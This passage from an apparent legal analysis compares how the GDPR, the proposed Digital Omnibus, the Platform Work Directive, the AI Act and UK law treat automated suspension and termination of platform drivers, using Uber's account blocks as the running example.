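The draft's rules on automated management would apply to platforms whose main establishment is in the Netherlands, following the GDPR's one-stop-shop mechanism. They would therefore cover Uber's decisions about drivers in Paris. A Dutch driver for Bolt, which has its headquarters in Estonia, would depend on Estonian law.

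This arrangement lets one regulator examine software that works the same way everywhere, and the AP could fine platforms up to the GDPR maximum. But a delay in The Hague can leave drivers elsewhere without protection, unless their own countries extend their rules to cover them. France, for example, could apply its rules to everyone who drives there, and Uber might then have to follow both French and Dutch law.

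The presumption of employment, by contrast, depends on where the driver works. In the Netherlands, Eurofound reports, it would apply if a platform met at least two of five criteria: capping pay, setting rules on conduct or appearance, supervising work electronically, restricting workers' freedom over hours and tasks, and limiting their freedom to find other customers. Uber's app tracks every trip, and its driver classes formerly required drivers to accept at least 85% of requests, so there is a good chance that Uber would meet two of the criteria. It could still try to prove that the driver was self-employed.

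### The proposed new Article 22

The Commission published the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. The proposal would rewrite the first two paragraphs of Article 22 and leave the safeguards in the third unchanged.

| | Current Article 22 | Proposed Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Main rule | People have a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with significant effects | Companies may make such decisions only in three listed cases |
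| Contract | Allowed if necessary to enter into or perform a contract | The same, even if a person could have made the decision |
| Law or explicit consent | Allowed | Allowed |
| Safeguards for decisions based on contract or consent | Human intervention, a chance to respond and a chance to contest | The same |

PPC Land describes this as turning an individual right into a set of conditions for companies. The change to the main rule is smaller than it looks, because the Court of Justice already held in its SCHUFA judgment that Article 22 is a prohibition with exceptions.

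The change to the contract exception is more important. Uber permanently blocked few drivers for low ratings, and a single employee could have reviewed those blocks. Under the proposal, this would no longer count against Uber.

The Commission says the aim is legal certainty. Companies do not always know how inconvenient human review must be before they may automate a decision. A lender that approves small loans in seconds could hire people to read every application, but its customers might be worse off. The proposal would let the lender automate with less legal risk, and applicants could still ask for a person to review a refusal.

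The strongest objection to the proposal is that it would apply the same relaxed test to loan applicants and platform drivers, who are in very different positions. Someone refused a loan can go to another lender the same day, while a driver who depends on one platform can lose all income before anyone reads an appeal. The proposal also relies more on people asking for human intervention, a right that many respondents in the AP's survey did not know they had.

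The European data protection authorities criticised the wider package in February 2026. They objected most strongly to its narrower definition of personal data, which would take some information outside the GDPR. The Austrian privacy group noyb attacked another change that would let companies refuse "abusive" requests for data. It warned that an employer could use this to withhold records of working hours in a pay dispute. French drivers wanted their Uber data for a similar purpose, so this change could matter as much to drivers as the new Article 22.

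The proposal had not become law by late August 2026, when PPC Land reported that the text was still changing. The European Parliament and the EU governments must both approve it before it can change the GDPR, and they can amend or drop any part of it.

### Would Uber's blocks have been lawful?

PPC Land is right that the analysis of Uber's conduct "would have looked different" under the proposed text, but Uber might still have lost.

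The decision itself would still have to be necessary for the contract. For suspected fraud, the AP could still argue that withholding the disputed part of a fare would often be enough. The Commission's explanatory text partly supports that argument, since under it a company should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods.

Permanent blocks for low ratings would be harder to defend. The AP's 2024 decision suggests that Uber now manages without a minimum rating. If so, it is hard to see why removing a driver with an average of 4.48 was ever necessary. Uber would have a better argument if employees still remove drivers for low ratings, because under the proposal it would not matter that a person could have made the decision.

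Uber would also have needed working safeguards, including a way for drivers to reach a person with the power to restore their accounts. The disagreement over whether drivers could appeal is secondary under the current law, because Uber first needs an exception, but it could decide the case under the proposal.

The finding that Uber told drivers too little would probably stand under the Omnibus proposal. The proposal relaxes the duty to inform people in some simple, low-risk situations, but not where a company makes automated decisions under Article 22. So the claim that the Omnibus would have made Uber's conduct lawful is too strong. It might have made short fraud suspensions lawful if drivers had a quick and genuine appeal, but it would have done much less for the rest of Uber's conduct.

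The proposal could affect Uber's current fine. Dutch law generally applies a more lenient rule to an offender if the rule takes effect before the case is finally decided. If the new Article 22 becomes law before Uber's appeals end, Uber could ask the court to apply it. The court would then have to answer the questions about necessity and safeguards.

For future account blocks, the Omnibus would matter much less to platforms than to banks or insurers. The Platform Work Directive applies in addition to the GDPR, so a person would have to decide on a suspension even if Article 22 allowed software to do it. This would not apply to drivers in countries that have not implemented the directive.

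### The AI Act

The AI Act, a 2024 EU regulation, sets rules for AI systems according to their risk. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that monitors and evaluates people at work, allocates tasks based on their behaviour, or makes decisions about ending their contracts. The list refers to work-related contractual relationships, and the act's recitals mention people who provide services through platforms, so the list does not exclude self-employed drivers.

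However, the AI Act applies only to software that counts as AI, which excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. A program that averages passenger ratings and blocks anyone below 4.5 would fall outside the act, although the GDPR covers it fully. The AI Act might not apply to Uber's fraud software either if people wrote all its rules, but it almost certainly would if the software learned from past cases which trips looked suspicious.

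The developer of a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, and override or stop it. A platform that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the act does not require a person to make each decision. A trained team could supervise the fraud software as a whole and let it suspend individual drivers on its own, which the Platform Work Directive would forbid.

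The platform would also have to tell drivers that it uses a high-risk system to make decisions about them or help make them. A driver seriously affected by a decision could ask the platform to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. As under the directive, this right would cover someone like driver 3, because it applies even when a decision is not fully automated.

These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the Parliament and the EU governments provisionally agreed in May 2026 on 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems used at work. A system in use before the rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly. A platform that keeps its old fraud model could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years, though few companies would want to leave such a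 model untouched because fraud methods change.

### The looser British rule

After leaving the EU, the UK kept the GDPR, including Article 22, in its own law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. Companies may now let software make significant decisions about people by itself in most cases, provided they have an ordinary legal basis for using the data. That basis can be their own legitimate interests, so they do not have to show that the decision was necessary for a contract.

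In return, the company must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The stricter rules still apply to sensitive data. A platform that blocks drivers because a selfie does not match a stored photograph would still need either explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or legal authorisation.

Under the new British rule, software could end the contract of Abdifatah Abdalla, the London driver with the two suspicious log-ins, on that evidence alone. Uber would then have to tell him about the decision and have a person look at his file if he asked. Under the Platform Work Directive, a person would have to make the decision before Abdalla lost any work.

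The British rule is cheaper for platforms and may work well enough when a decision is easy to reverse. For a driver, it has the same weakness as the Omnibus, because the income stops before any review, and the driver has to ask for one. The rule also makes a good notice much more important, since a message that mentions only "fraudulent activity" gives a driver little to contest. Uber's old messages might therefore have caused it trouble even under this looser rule.

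### The laws compared

| Law | May software suspend a driver alone? | May it terminate alone? | What must the platform tell the driver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR today | Only under an exception, if the effect is significant; very short blocks are open to dispute | Only under an exception | In advance, that software decides, by what logic and with what consequences; on request, how it reached the result |
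| GDPR with the proposed Omnibus | As today, but the contract exception is easier to use | As today, but the contract exception is easier to use | Largely the same as today |
| Platform Work Directive, once in national law | No | No | By the first working day, the main factors, their importance and the grounds for blocks; written reasons by the day a block takes effect, except for business users |
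| AI Act, from 2 December 2027 under the agreed delay | The act does not forbid it, but trained people must oversee high-risk systems | The same | That it uses a high-risk system; on request, the system's role in a decision with serious effects |
| UK law since February 2026 | Yes, with safeguards, unless it uses sensitive data | Yes, on the same conditions | That software made a significant decision, with a chance to respond, contest it and reach a person |
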